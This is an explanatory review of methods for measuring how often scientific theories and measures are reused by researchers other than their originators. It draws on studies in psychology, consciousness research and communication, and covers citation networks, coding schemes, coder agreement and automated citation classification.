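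Deng and colleagues say these areas are closely connected. Their evidence is a diagram in which thicker lines join clusters that cite each other more often. They give no figure for the share of citations between clusters, but it can be estimated from the numbers they do report. If all clusters have about the same number of links per paper, the in-group share expected by chance is the sum of the squared cluster sizes, measured as fractions of the core, which is 0.175. Adding Q gives an observed share of about 0.61. Papers cite their own cluster much more than chance predicts, but about four in ten citations go to a different cluster.

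The subjects also share vocabulary. "Markov chain Monte Carlo", a family of computer methods for drawing random samples, is a typical keyword of two clusters, and "longitudinal data" is typical of two others. Statisticians in different subfields seem to use many of the same tools, which would give them a reason to cite one another.

This evidence concerns the centre of the field. The core contains only 13 per cent of the papers in the dataset, and requiring 13 links excludes the papers most likely to be isolated. The figures for the giant component have a similar weakness. The giant component contains 98.97 per cent of the papers in the co-citation network, but that network excludes the 41 per cent of the dataset with no co-citation links, so the giant component contains only about 58 per cent of all the papers. Some of the missing papers are probably well connected to work outside the 62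 journals, and many of the papers from 2025 have no reference list in the data. Even inside the network, 91 per cent of the co-citation links have a weight of one or two, so requiring a weight of at least three would remove them.

### Concentrated citation in large fields

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans give reasons to doubt that a field does well when its researchers all cite the same works, and so to doubt that fragmentation is the main obstacle to progress. They analysed about 1.8 billion citations among some 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many.

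Chu and Evans found that when a field publishes more papers per year, a larger share of citations goes to papers that are already highly cited. The list of most cited papers changes less from year to year, and a new paper is less likely ever to join it. The new papers that do become highly cited do not usually build up a readership gradually. Chu and Evans suggest that researchers with too much to read fall back on works that everyone in the field will recognise, which makes it hard for new ideas to get sustained attention.

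This complicates the use of shared references as a measure of a field's health. A field of this kind could have strong bibliographic coupling and low modularity because its papers all cite the same canon. Shwed and Bearman's method might class it as having reached consensus, and Fanelli and Glänzel's measure of shared references would place it nearer the hard sciences. But its researchers might cite the same works because they agree, or because they have no time to look for others. Growth could also help lower modularity by concentrating citations on works that every cluster cites.

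The evidence that such fields progress more slowly is less direct. Chu and Evans show that papers from years with heavy output are less likely to be disruptive, but their measure of disruption is based on citations. A paper's disruption score rises when a later paper cites it but none of the works in its reference list, and falls when a later paper cites both. Longer reference lists alone can therefore lower the score, because a later paper that cites more works is more likely to include one of the earlier ones.

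## Counting who uses a theory besides its originators

To find out whether a theory has outside use, an analyst has to follow it through the literature:

1. Decide what counts as a theory, and list the theories in the corpus.
2. Find the publication that introduced each one. Its authors are the originators.
3. Find the later papers that name the theory or cite that publication.
4. Read each paper and code it as a mention, an application or a test.
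5. Mark whether the paper shares an author with the publication from step 2.

### Finding a theory and its first publication

McPhetres, Albayrak-Aydemir and colleagues (2021), in *A decade of theory as reflected in Psychological Science (2009–2019)*, needed a definition of theory that ten coders could apply to a journal's articles. They defined a theory as a framework for understanding some aspect of the natural world that can make predictions or guide how people interpret findings. Single effects and ordinary hypotheses did not qualify. Articles also had to name the theory, so phrases like "psychological theory" did not count.

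The results depend on how "theory" is defined and which search words are used. If every small hypothesis counts as a theory, the list fills up with ideas that nobody used again. McPhetres and colleagues searched for "theory" and "theories", then searched for "hypothesis" to check how much they had missed. In 202 of the 2,225 articles (9 per cent), authors used "hypothesis" for something that met the definition of a theory.

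Finding a theory's first publication is hard because the originators often didn't name the theory. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, studied phrases that physicists recognise as referring to one particular discovery, such as "quantum discord". In 78.8 per cent of the 880 founding papers, the phrase does not appear in the title or abstract. The earliest paper with the theory's name in its title may therefore be by someone else, and a count that starts from that paper would treat the wrong people as the originators.

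It is safer to check which work authors cite when they use a theory's name. Meng and colleagues did this with a program that sorts phrases and cited works into topics. Specialists checked 20 topics and chose their founding papers, and the program had found nine in ten of these papers. Some topics had two founding papers by different people, who should all count as originators.

### Mention, application and test

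Suppose a laboratory proposes that the sleeping brain replays the day's hardest material first. A paper that lists this theory among the reasons to study sleep only mentions it. If researchers use the theory to decide which words to teach volunteers just before bed, they apply it. If they use it to predict that a nap will help people remember hard words more than easy ones, and then check the prediction, they test it. A coder who is unsure can ask whether the paper's design, measurements or conclusions would change without the theory. If none would, the paper only mentions it.

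Health researchers already have a form for this kind of coding. *Self-management interventions for skin care in people with a spinal cord injury* uses the Theory Coding Scheme, a checklist of 19 yes-or-no items about programmes meant to change people's behaviour. The items cover six questions:

- Do the authors mention a theory?
- Does the programme target the concepts in the theory?
- Did the authors use the theory to choose participants or tailor the programme?
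- Did they measure the theory's concepts?
- Did they test the theory?
- Did they refine it?

The first question identifies a mention, the next three identify kinds of application, and the fifth identifies a test. *Effect of implementation interventions on nurses' behaviour in clinical practice*, a plan for a review, proposes to score each study out of 22 by adding up the answers to a version of the checklist. This total is less useful for studying reuse, because a study can score well without testing a theory.

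Simpler codes also lose information. *Do Combinations of Behavior Change Techniques That Occur Frequently in Interventions Reflect Underlying Theory?* gives a report 0 if it names no theory, 1 if it mentions a theory that did not clearly guide the programme, and 2 if a theory did guide it. This scale separates mentioning a theory from applying it but has no code for testing one. *How theory is used and articulated in qualitative research* uses five levels, from theory that seems absent to theory applied throughout. It found that only a minority of papers used theory consistently, which a coder who read only the introductions would miss.

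### Four measures of reuse

Once the coding is done, the analyst can count applications and tests and leave out mentions. Here are the results for five imaginary theories, counting only uses after the introducing publication:

| Theory | All uses | Uses by originators | Outside uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| W | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 10 | 8 |

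The share of theories used once is 2 out of 5, or 40 per cent. The share with any outside use is also 40 per cent, because only V and X have any. The originators' share of all uses is 10 out of 18, or 56 per cent. Concentration, the leading theory's share of outside uses, is 7 out of 8, or 88 per cent.

Any one of these figures could mislead on its own. Outsiders account for 44 per cent of all uses, but nearly all of their uses are of V, so the figure can overstate how widely theories are exchanged. Originators account for seven of the eight uses of the other theories. W has the second-highest number of uses, but only its originators have used it. A single coding change, treating X's only outside use as a mention, would cut the share of theories with any outside use from 40 to 20 per cent.

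Studies must also follow the same rule on whether the paper that introduces a theory counts as a use. If the totals in the table had included the five introducing papers as uses by originators, removing them would leave 13 uses, only 5 of them (38 per cent) by originators, and Y and Z would have none. "Used once" can therefore mean that a theory had one later use or that it had none, and a study should define the term. Theories with no later use should stay on the list, because omitting them would make reuse look more common than it is.

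### Allowing for age

Outside researchers have had little time to use a theory introduced last year. If Y and Z are that recent, leaving them out raises the share of theories with any outside use from 2 in 5 to 2 in 3, and none of the remaining theories has been used only once.

The remedy is to count uses of every theory over the same length of time. An analyst might count only uses within five years of the publication that introduced the theory, and exclude theories less than five years old. This misses theories that outsiders take up late, so repeating the count with a ten-year window is worthwhile.

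### Use without a citation

A theory can become so familiar that people stop citing its source. Merton called this obliteration by incorporation. Bornmann and Leibel's example is Ronald Fisher's 1925 work, which laid the groundwork for many of today's statistical methods but which scientists rarely cite.

Meng and colleagues define a hidden citation as a paper's use of a discovery's characteristic phrase without citing any founding paper. In physics, they estimate that founding papers receive about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones (a ratio of 0.98 to 1), though they consider figures for individual papers provisional. Twenty years after the founding paper, the chance that a paper using the phrase also cites the source has fallen by about 20 per cent. That chance is also lower for discoveries that papers mention more often (a correlation of −0.61). Searching by citation alone will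 therefore tend to miss the most uses for the theories that have spread furthest.

Searching the full text of papers for the theory's name, as well as looking for citations, finds uses that citations alone miss. If full text is unavailable, it helps to look for papers that cite another paper citing the founding work. In three of the four topics that Meng and colleagues examined closely, around 60 per cent of the papers with hidden citations did this. Both methods find only candidate papers, which someone still has to code.

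Obliteration, in which a theory becomes so familiar that people stop citing it, probably can't explain why many theories have no outside use. The founding papers in the physics study had 434 ordinary citations on average, compared with 1.4 for all the physics papers in the corpus. A theory that outsiders have barely noticed is unlikely to have become that familiar to them.

Renaming is harder to handle, because a search for the old name misses papers that use only the new one. Suppose Y is X under a new name, proposed by different people. Their one use of Y then counts as an outside use of X. After merging the two, there are four theories, half of them have outside use, and originators account for 9 of the 18 uses instead of 10. The paper that introduced Y may be another outside use of X. To find such cases, an analyst can ask specialists for alternative names and compare what the theories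 predict. People may disagree about whether two theories are the same, so it is best to report the results with and without the mergers.

### Students and close collaborators

Former students and coauthors of the originators count as outsiders when they apply the theory, unless they helped write the publication that introduced it. Their use is weaker evidence that the theory has spread, because they may have learned it from the originators in person.

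People cite those close to them more often than chance would predict. *Citation proximus* (2025) reports that, excluding self-citations, citing and cited papers are typically about four steps apart in the co-authorship network, compared with six for other pairs of papers. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,746 papers from natural language processing conferences. Authors cited their own work or that of direct co-authors in 9.8 per cent of supporting citations and 7.3 per cent of contrasting ones. These figures cover only people with a traceable publication record, and in only 26.5 per cent of the citations was at least one citing author connected to a cited author in the network.

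An analyst can correct for this by borrowing the limits that Wallace and colleagues set for distant citations, and also excluding the originators' co-authors, or those people's co-authors as well. Suppose that people who had already published with the originators account for two of V's seven outside uses and X's only one. Excluding direct co-authors then leaves five outside uses, all of V, so only one theory in five has any. The originators and their co-authors account for the other 13 of the 18 uses, or 72 per cent.

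Excluding too many people would hide outside use. *A network-based citation indicator of scientific performance* (2018) measured the distance from each cited author to the closest author of the citing paper and found an average of only 2.5 steps in 2010. A rule that excluded everyone within two steps could remove many people who had no personal contact with the originators, and in a small field it might remove almost everyone. It is best to report outside use at several distances and, as Wallace and colleagues do for citations, compare the number of close users with the number expected by chance.

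Co-authorship with a theory's originators should count as a tie only if it came before the use in question, because someone who applies a theory and later works with its originators was still an outsider at the time. Very long author lists also need a limit, and Liu and colleagues capped team size at 25 when they built their network. Students who never published with their supervisors are missing from co-authorship networks, but an analyst can look for them in thesis records and acknowledgements.

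### How well human coders agree

In the conference papers that Liu and colleagues studied, 60 per cent of citations only mentioned the cited work. Coders can exclude such citations only if they agree on which ones are mere mentions.

In the study by McPhetres and colleagues, two people independently coded each of 1,605 articles that used the word "theory" or "theories". They agreed on whether the article named a specific theory in 78 per cent of cases, and on whether it claimed to test one in 74 per cent. Some of this agreement is due to chance, which kappa corrects for:

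κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.45 for naming a theory and only 0.24 for testing one. The figures for testing imply that both coders saw a claimed test in about 9 per cent of articles and only one did in another 26 per cent. A third person settled the disagreements, so the share of articles counted as claiming to test a theory could have been anywhere from 9 to 35 per cent. It ended up at 15 per cent.

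Practice and clearer rules can help coders agree. The review plan *Effect of implementation interventions on nurses' behaviour in clinical practice* requires trial rounds until agreement reaches 0.70 on a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one half, which is equivalent to agreeing on 85 per cent of judgements. But this standard is too easy to meet for rare codes. If two coders each label a random 5 per cent of papers as tests, they will agree on about 90 per cent and score 0.81, although ordinary kappa would be 0. A study should therefore also report how many papers both coders labelled as tests.

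### Automated coding and typed citations

Programs can code far more papers than people can. Most of them label each citation by its purpose, such as "uses" or "disputes", which produces a network of typed citations. Their accuracy depends heavily on the set of labels. In *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?*, Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested 12 fairly small language models that anyone can download. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of a program's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). The best F1 with prompting alone was about 78 out of 100 with three labels, but only 65 with six, which included "uses" and "extends".

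*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) sorts citations to AI models into background, uses and extends. These labels are close to those needed to count theory reuse because they separate mentioning a model from applying it. Existing classifiers gave mixed results, so the study used language models, some of which took the whole paper as input rather than just the sentence with the citation.

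Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran (2026), in *Reading Between the Citations*, also went beyond single sentences. For 127 papers on a problem in computer vision, they collected every paragraph in which one paper cites another. A language model then labelled each passage with one or more of four types: critique, adoption, benchmark or neutral. This produced 8,260 typed citations, about half of them neutral. When one of the three researchers labelled 150 passages by hand, the model's average F1 against those labels was 0.892. It was only 0.66 on an outside set of sentences labelled by other people. The second test used shorter texts from other fields, which may explain part of the drop. But the first test also favoured the model, because its only human labeller worked from the same instructions.

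Adoption is the label closest to application. The model found every adoption in the 150 passages, but only 77.5 per cent of the passages it labelled as adoption were correct. The published figures imply that it found 31 true adoptions and mislabelled 9 of the other 119 passages, an error rate of about 8 per cent. This could badly distort the share of theories with any outside use, because a single paper is enough to count a theory as used. If ten outside papers merely mention a theory and the errors are independent, there is a 54 per cent chance that the model will wrongly label at least one of them as adoption.

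This kind of program is therefore better for screening than for the final count. A person could have found all 31 real cases of adoption in the 150 passages by reading only the 40 that the model labelled as adoption. Someone should also read a random sample of the rejected passages, because a program that finds every case in one field may miss some in another.

A typed link does not always come from a citation. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a network of 573,126 links among 32,559 papers on language processing, machine learning and computer vision, using six labels for the links. Three people checked 300 of the links, and a majority judged the label correct for 79.9 per cent, ranging from 87 per cent for "direct extension" to 63 per cent for "dispute". The figures for these two labels are rough because each is based on only 15 links. The checkers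 also saw the program's label before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree. Many of the links wrongly labelled "dispute" came from phrases such as "in contrast to", which authors often use to describe a difference in method.

The larger problem for studying reuse is that the program infers links from the papers' text, not from their reference lists. It labels a paper a direct extension of another if their abstracts are very similar and they appeared within two years of each other. Two groups that reached the same idea independently could meet that standard. Muntakim and colleagues compared the overall pattern with real citations and found a similar separation between the three fields, but this does not show that any particular link is a case of reuse.

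Language models may also change the citations that researchers count. Liu and colleagues hid citations in the conference papers and asked six language models to fill the gaps. The models cited work by the authors or their direct co-authors in no more than 1.6 per cent of cases, compared with 7 to 10 per cent for the human authors. They also usually wrote more supporting citations. If researchers accept such suggestions without reading the works, outsiders will mention theories approvingly more often without using them any more.

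## How often theories, constructs and measures are reused in psychology

Some psychologists complain that their field has too little theory, and others that it has too many theories. McPhetres and colleagues checked both complaints against articles in the journal *Psychological Science*. They reasoned that most articles should describe or explore something without testing a theory if theory is scarce, and that nearly every article should test one if theories are too plentiful.

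### Theories named in one journal

*Psychological Science* publishes work from every area of psychology and requires articles to have theoretical significance. McPhetres and colleagues examined its articles from 2009 to 2019, excluding comments, editorials and other articles without original data. They also excluded some replications, although a replication by other researchers is a form of reuse.

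Of the remaining 2,225 articles, 1,605 contained the word "theory" or "theories". Coders who did not know the purpose of the study recorded whether each of these articles named a specific theory and whether it explicitly claimed to test a prediction derived from one. Writing that "cognitive theory" predicts something and adding a string of references did not count as naming a specific theory, because the prediction could be the authors' own reading of those works.

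| | Articles | Share of all 2,225 |
|---|---|---|
| Used the word "theory" | 1,194 | 53.66% |
| Used "theory" or "theories" | 1,605 | 72.1% |
| Named a specific theory | 539 | 24.2% |
| Claimed to test a theory's prediction | 246 | 11.1% |

The published figure for testing a theory, 15.33 per cent, is a share of the 1,605 articles, not of all 2,225. It is also imprecise because the coders often disagreed, which McPhetres and colleagues blame largely on vague writing. Readers often can't tell whether a theory guided a study or the authors noticed a resemblance afterwards. The number of articles that named a theory is also uncertain, since a breakdown by type of data adds up to 390 instead of 539. Still, most articles clearly did not claim to test a theory, which fits the complaint that theory is scarce.

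Under slightly broader rules, McPhetres and colleagues found 359 named theories, most of which appeared in only one article. Each theory appeared in 1.99 articles on average, for a total of about 714 mentions. The 11 most common theories accounted for 161 of these mentions, or 23 per cent. Signal detection theory appeared in the most articles (27), followed by prospect theory (21), which describes how people choose between risky options, and attachment theory (17), which concerns the bonds between children and their carers.

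Some of the leading theories are more mathematical tools than explanations of behaviour. Signal detection theory separates how well people can detect something from how willing they are to say they detected it. Item response theory relates answers on a test to the ability the test is supposed to measure. These two and game theory account for 49 of the 161 mentions. Researchers can share such tools without agreeing on any explanation of how the mind works.

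A theory that appears once in *Psychological Science* may be common elsewhere. Suppose a theory appears in 50 psychology articles over the 11 years, the journal publishes one in every hundred articles in the field, and chance decides where each one appears. The theory then has a 60 per cent chance of never appearing in the journal. If it does appear, it has a 77 per cent chance of appearing only once. A small sample of the literature would therefore probably contain many theories mentioned only once, even if dozens of articles used most theories. The journal's limit of 2,000 words per article may also have discouraged authors from naming theories.

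The list is also consistent with the citation maps that show psychology divided into a few large schools, because members of the same school can cite the same works and still name different theories.

The naming rule can miss theories that guided a study, because an author may rely on a theory without naming it, or may call it a model. It can also overstate use, because a passing mention in the discussion counts towards the list of 359. Authors may also add a theory after seeing the results. McPhetres and colleagues cite estimates that 27 to 58 per cent of scientists admit to presenting hypotheses they formed afterwards as if they had held them beforehand.

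Preregistration, in which researchers file their hypotheses and methods in advance, makes this harder. From 2014 onwards, 13 of 83 preregistered articles (15.7 per cent) claimed to test a theory, compared with 84 of the other 654 (12.8 per cent). If the two rates had been equal, about 11 preregistered articles would have made the claim, two fewer than did.

McPhetres and colleagues did not separate a theory's originators from its other users, so their figures cannot show whether psychologists avoid using each other's theories. A theory mentioned once could be a new one that nobody took up or an old one that an article borrowed from another field. If a theory was mentioned twice, both mentions might come from the laboratory that proposed it. Because the supplement lists all 359 theories, someone could trace each one to its first publication and check whether the same authors wrote the later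 articles that mention it.

### Constructs and measures

Measures are easier to track than theories because databases already record their use. A measure is a questionnaire, test or laboratory task, and a construct is the quality researchers want it to capture, such as self-esteem. In *A Fragmented Field*, Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) combined two large American Psychological Association databases that cover about 30 years of research: PsycTests, which catalogues measures, and PsycInfo, which indexes publications and records which measures each study used. They found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures every year and use most measures very few times.

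Davies and Pickett, in an article for the website BehavioralEconomics.com, report the study's finding that psychologists have published 43,000 new measures since 1993 and that 53 per cent of these never appeared outside the paper that introduced them. If the databases are complete, the share of measures that no other researchers have used is at least 53 per cent, and probably higher, because some of the rest may have been reused only by their originators. However, some of the measures are too recent for other researchers to have had much time to adopt them.

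*Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023) identifies seven measures with more than 10,000 uses each. Six assess depression, anxiety or psychosis, and the seventh is the Rosenberg self-esteem scale. The paper used the same kind of records as *A Fragmented Field*, which all four of its authors also worked on.

One way to summarise such uneven use is Shannon entropy:

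H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is measure i's share of all uses. Raising e to the power H gives the Hill-Shannon diversity, which is the number of equally popular measures that would have the same entropy. If one of four measures has 70 per cent of the uses and the others have 10 per cent each, H is 0.94 and the diversity is 2.6, so the field is about as varied as one that uses two or three measures equally.

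*A fragmented field*, the online supplement to the preprint of the 2025 study, gives the diversity for psychology as a whole and for five subfields:

| Field | Hill-Shannon diversity of measures |
|---|---|
| Personality and social psychology | 919 |
| Industrial and organisational psychology | 671 |
| Health and clinical psychology | 499 |
| Educational and developmental psychology | 429 |
| Cognitive psychology | 132 |
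| All of psychology | 1,626 |

These figures don't show which subfield has the most unnecessary measures. Personality and social psychologists may study more constructs than cognitive psychologists do, and a subfield with more publications has more chances to introduce measures. Cognitive psychologists also rely heavily on laboratory tasks, which a catalogue of tests may cover less fully. To detect duplication, an analyst would need to know the diversity of measures within each construct.

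The evidence on change over time is less clear than the evidence on rare use. Anvari and colleagues report in the journal version that fragmentation is increasing, with no trend towards consensus. In the preprint abstract they called this increase "slight", but they omitted that word from the journal abstract. Elson and colleagues had earlier described the literature as fairly consistently fragmented. They saw the same pattern for new constructs, for measures, and for original measures grouped with their revisions and translations, so it doesn't depend on counting every translation as a new measure. The safest reading is that psychologists have not converged on common measures and that any increase in fragmentation is small.

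Part of the difference could also come from the score Elson and colleagues used, a normalised entropy that is close to 0 when a few measures dominate and close to 100 per cent when researchers use all measures equally often. Normalising H usually means dividing it by the logarithm of the number of measures. A field with 100 equally popular measures and a field with 1,000 then both score 100 per cent, although their Hill-Shannon diversities are 100 and 1,000. The number of measures can therefore grow a great deal without changing the normalised score.

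Test names also make reuse harder to measure. Elson and colleagues found 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale" in PsycTests. Tests with different names may measure the same thing, and researchers who say they use the same test may drop questions or score answers differently. The databases can therefore overstate agreement when researchers modify a test and understate it when two tests differ only in name.

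Researchers can reuse a theory yet create many different measures for it. PsycTests contains 19 tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire". The theory predicts what people will do from their intentions, and their intentions from their attitudes, the social pressure they perceive and the control they think they have. Studies with these questionnaires would be counted under one theory but divided among 19 measures.

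### Experiments on four theories of consciousness

*Theoretical Models of Consciousness* (2021) identified 29 theories of consciousness in 68 articles. Yaron, Melloni and colleagues (2021), in *The Consciousness Theories Studies (ConTraSt) database*, examined four that had already attracted wide interest. The database therefore can't show what share of theories are used by researchers other than their originators, but it does show how researchers use well-known ones.

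They searched for papers that named one of the four theories in the title, abstract or keywords, or that cited one of 12 key papers, three for each theory. The search covered 2001 to October 2019 and returned 6,938 records. Filters for language, document type, subject area and the use of brain measurements reduced these to 884 papers, which Itay Yaron read in full. He rejected 190 because they mentioned a theory without using it to interpret any findings. The final database contained 412 experiments from 365 papers.

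Yaron also coded the methods, the results and the authors' own verdict on each theory, and Liad Mudrik settled doubtful cases. They accepted every verdict, even when they thought it was wrong, which kept their own views of the theories out of the coding. But because there was only one main coder, there is no measure of how often a second coder would have agreed.

The four theories differ in where they locate consciousness in the brain and in the kinds of experiment that support them. Experiments on content compare, for example, the brain activity of people who see a faint picture with that of people who miss it. Experiments on state compare people who are awake with people who are asleep or under anaesthesia. Some experiments ask participants to report what they experience, while others avoid asking.

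| Theory | How consciousness arises | Experiments | Type of most supporting experiments | Method of most supporting experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace | A frontal and parietal network broadcasts information across the brain | 224 | Content (73%) | Report (58%) |
| Recurrent processing | Signals loop between lower and higher brain areas | 140 | Content (97%) | Report (80%) |
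| Integrated information | The parts of a system affect one another as an irreducible whole, probably at the back of the brain | 101 | State (79%) | No report (85%) |
| Higher-order thought | The brain represents its own first-order representations | 12 | Content (100%) | Report (100%) |

The counts of experiments add up to more than 412 because some experiments bear on more than one theory. The count for higher-order thought is low partly because of the inclusion rules. The initial search found 532 papers for this theory, but most were not empirical or did not report brain data.

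Only 35 per cent of the experiments were designed to test a theory's prediction. In another 41 per cent, the theory first appeared in the discussion, and in the remaining 24 per cent, the introduction mentioned a theory without deriving a clear hypothesis from it. Only 7 per cent tested predictions of more than one theory. Del Pin, Skóra and colleagues (2021) also surveyed the literature in *Comparing theories of consciousness* and found that most publications concentrated on a single theory.

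Only 62 of the 412 experiments (15 per cent) challenged at least one theory. Experiments designed to test a prediction challenged a theory more often than expected by chance, and those interpreted using a theory only afterwards did so less often. An author who looks for a theory to explain a finding will tend to choose one that fits, so counting both kinds of experiment as equal support would make all the theories look stronger than they are.

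Yaron and colleagues recorded whether each experiment set out to test a theory, but not whether its authors favoured the theory or had helped to create it. Their figures therefore don't show how much of each theory's support comes from its proponents. The database contains the authors' names, so an analyst could check whether the same people wrote each theory's first publication or any of the 12 key papers.

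There is indirect evidence that each theory's supporters find what the theory predicts. The workspace theory predicts that the neural signs of consciousness appear late, while recurrent processing theory predicts that they appear early. The signs appeared at 290 milliseconds on average in experiments supporting the workspace theory and at 246 milliseconds in those supporting recurrent processing theory. Among supporting experiments designed to test the theories, the averages were further apart, at 340 and 228 milliseconds. Similarly, the brain areas found in each theory's supporting experiments largely matched its predictions, even though nearly the whole brain had been linked to consciousness in one experiment or another.

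Yaron and colleagues worry that supporters of each theory may be confirming it while ignoring other findings. But some of the match between each theory and the results of its supporting experiments comes from how they grouped the experiments. An experiment that tested the workspace theory and found only early activity would probably count as a challenge, so its result would not enter the average for supporting experiments. The groups would therefore differ somewhat even if researchers were unbiased. A fairer comparison would include every experiment designed to test each theory, whatever its authors concluded.

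The timings also suggest that researchers have considerable freedom in interpreting their data. The P3 is an electrical response that proponents of the workspace theory once treated as a clear marker of consciousness. Across the experiments, its earliest reported time ranged from 130 to 908 milliseconds.

### Predicting the theory from the method

Yaron and colleagues then tested whether they could predict which theory an experiment would support from its methods alone. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. For each experiment, they trained the program on the other 411 and had it predict whether the experiment supported the workspace theory, integrated information theory or recurrent processing theory. They left out higher-order thought because it had too few experiments.

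The predictions were right 80.34 per cent of the time, compared with 67.64 per cent for always giving the more common answer for each theory. Information about methods therefore removed about 39 per cent of the errors. The most useful item was whether the experiment concerned state or content. The use of reports, measures of connectivity between brain areas, and subjective measures of consciousness also helped.

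Most of this predictive power seems to come from the split between state and content. Yaron and colleagues also tested each type of experiment separately, using only the experimental procedure or only the brain-measurement technique to make predictions. For experiments on state, neither did better than chance. For experiments on content, the technique gave 62.7 per cent accuracy against a chance level of 56.7 per cent, and the procedure did not do reliably better than chance after a correction for multiple tests. These tests used less data and fewer features than the main one, so they could have missed a weak bias.

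Cleeremans suggests in *Theory as adversarial collaboration* that the theories address different aspects of consciousness, which could explain the result without researchers choosing methods to favour their theory. Someone who wants to explain anaesthesia will study different people from someone who wants to explain why a viewer missed a picture. But according to Yaron and colleagues, proponents of all four theories claim to explain both, so this is not a division of labour. Part of what each theory is supposed to explain remains largely untested, while proponents of a rival theory collect evidence on that part.

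Cleeremans recommends adversarial collaborations, in which proponents of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment that could count against one of them. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *COGITATE* (2025) describes a preregistered project of this kind on the workspace and integrated information theories. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the project. Its authors include Stanislas Dehaene and Giulio Tononi, who helped originate the two theories, so a strict count of outside use would exclude the paper, even though a jointly designed test is more demanding than most applications by outsiders. Such counts need a separate category for tests that rivals carry out together.

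Such tests may not lead researchers to agree on one theory. Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, think such agreement is unlikely. They examined some of the most widely debated evidence in the field and concluded that even this evidence had done little to advance the debates between theories.

### The case for variety

Low reuse may be reasonable in a field with a varied subject. Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, against Elson and colleagues' call for standard measures. They point out that a questionnaire that works for one age group, language or culture may not work for another. The same could be true of the 19 questionnaires on planned behaviour, since questions about exercise are of little use in a study of recycling.

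Iliescu and colleagues also argue that one construct may need several measures because researchers have several theories of it. Their example is psychopathy, for which no single measure covers all the theoretical perspectives. They expect new measures to compete, with researchers abandoning most and widely adopting a few. On this view, thousands of measures with hardly any users are a normal by-product of the search for good ones.

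A similar defence is possible for theories. People form friendships, remember faces and choose pensions in different ways, and a small theory of each may be more accurate than one large theory of all three. If so, researchers who study one of these topics have no reason to use a theory of another, and a low rate of outside use would not be a fault.

However, competition can only improve theories or measures if researchers compare them. When a measure has never appeared outside the paper that introduced it, other researchers have had little chance to find out whether it is better than its rivals. Only 7 per cent of the consciousness experiments tested more than one theory. Iliescu and colleagues offer general mental ability as a success for proliferation, but this example also involved comparison. Psychologists trust its many tests partly because their results agree, which they could only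 discover by comparing the tests.

The number of theories alone can't show whether the defence is right. Suppose two fields each have 20 theories, used only by their originators. In the first field, each theory explains a different phenomenon. In the second, ten theories are rival explanations of one phenomenon and the other ten are rival explanations of another. If the theories had the same numbers of uses in both fields, the four measures of reuse would be the same. But a varied subject would explain the number of theories only in the first field.

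An analyst should therefore first group theories by what they explain. Where a small theory overlaps with a broader one, researchers could compare their predictions on new data. For example, a theory of why teenagers postpone homework and a general theory of procrastination could both predict how long a new group of teenagers will delay an assignment. If the small theory is more accurate, it is worth keeping even if nobody uses it to study office workers. If the general theory is equally accurate, the small one adds nothing for that purpose. Supporters of both theories should record their predictions before anyone collects the data, so that neither side can adjust its theory to fit.

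A similar test for measures is to give the new measure and an existing one to the same people and see whether the new one improves predictions of something else, such as later grades. Elson and colleagues want journals to require this kind of evidence from a separate sample before publishing a study that uses a new measure. Iliescu and colleagues reply that few research teams have the time and participants to check every aspect of a measure's validity. Both groups support an open repository of measures, which would at least help researchers find existing measures before writing new ones.

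A more basic obstacle for theories is that most in psychology consist of verbal statements, as McPhetres and colleagues note, and some may not make a prediction definite enough to test. Researchers could draw a random sample of small theories, record how many make a testable prediction, and compare those with broader rivals. The share that predict better than their rivals would indicate how much of the proliferation the subject's variety can justify.

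## Theory reuse in communication, software engineering and health research

Like psychology, other fields have many theories that few of their researchers share. Researchers have made similar counts of theories in communication, software engineering, management and health research, but some looked in textbooks, some in reports of experiments and others in citations.

### Communication textbooks

Craig (1999) argued in *Communication Theory as a Field* that communication theory was not yet a field, because theorists mostly ignored everyone outside their own specialty. He cited a count by James Anderson, who in 1996 found 249 distinct theories in seven communication theory textbooks. Of these, 195 (78 per cent) appeared in only one book and 18 (7 per cent) in more than three. Craig thought that in a real field, more than half of the introductory textbooks would agree on more than 7 per cent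 of the essential contents.

The figure of 78 per cent overstates how much the books differed. The other 36 theories must have appeared in two or three books each, so an average book covered between 48 and 61 theories. About 28 of those, or roughly half, were in none of the other books, and between 10 and 18 were in the widely shared group. The 7 per cent figure is also sensitive to individual authors, since a single book with 100 obscure theories would have lowered it to 5 per cent.

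A theory's place in a textbook is also poor evidence that anyone uses it. Craig complains that communication scholars borrowed theories from other disciplines, listed them in textbooks and did little else with most of them. His worst example is Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information, which communication scholars presented as a sign that their field could be scientific but seldom used in their research.

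Craig wanted theorists to argue with one another, not to agree on a single unified theory. He sorted their theories into seven traditions, such as the rhetorical and the cybernetic, to give them something in common to argue about. Other authors have cited the article widely, but Craig says in *Reflection on “Communication Theory as a Field”* that they mostly do so as a gesture towards the field or one of the traditions, and that the article's influence on new theoretical work has been diffuse. It is a good example of a work with many mentions and few applications, although this is Craig's impression and not a coded count.

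### Software engineering experiments

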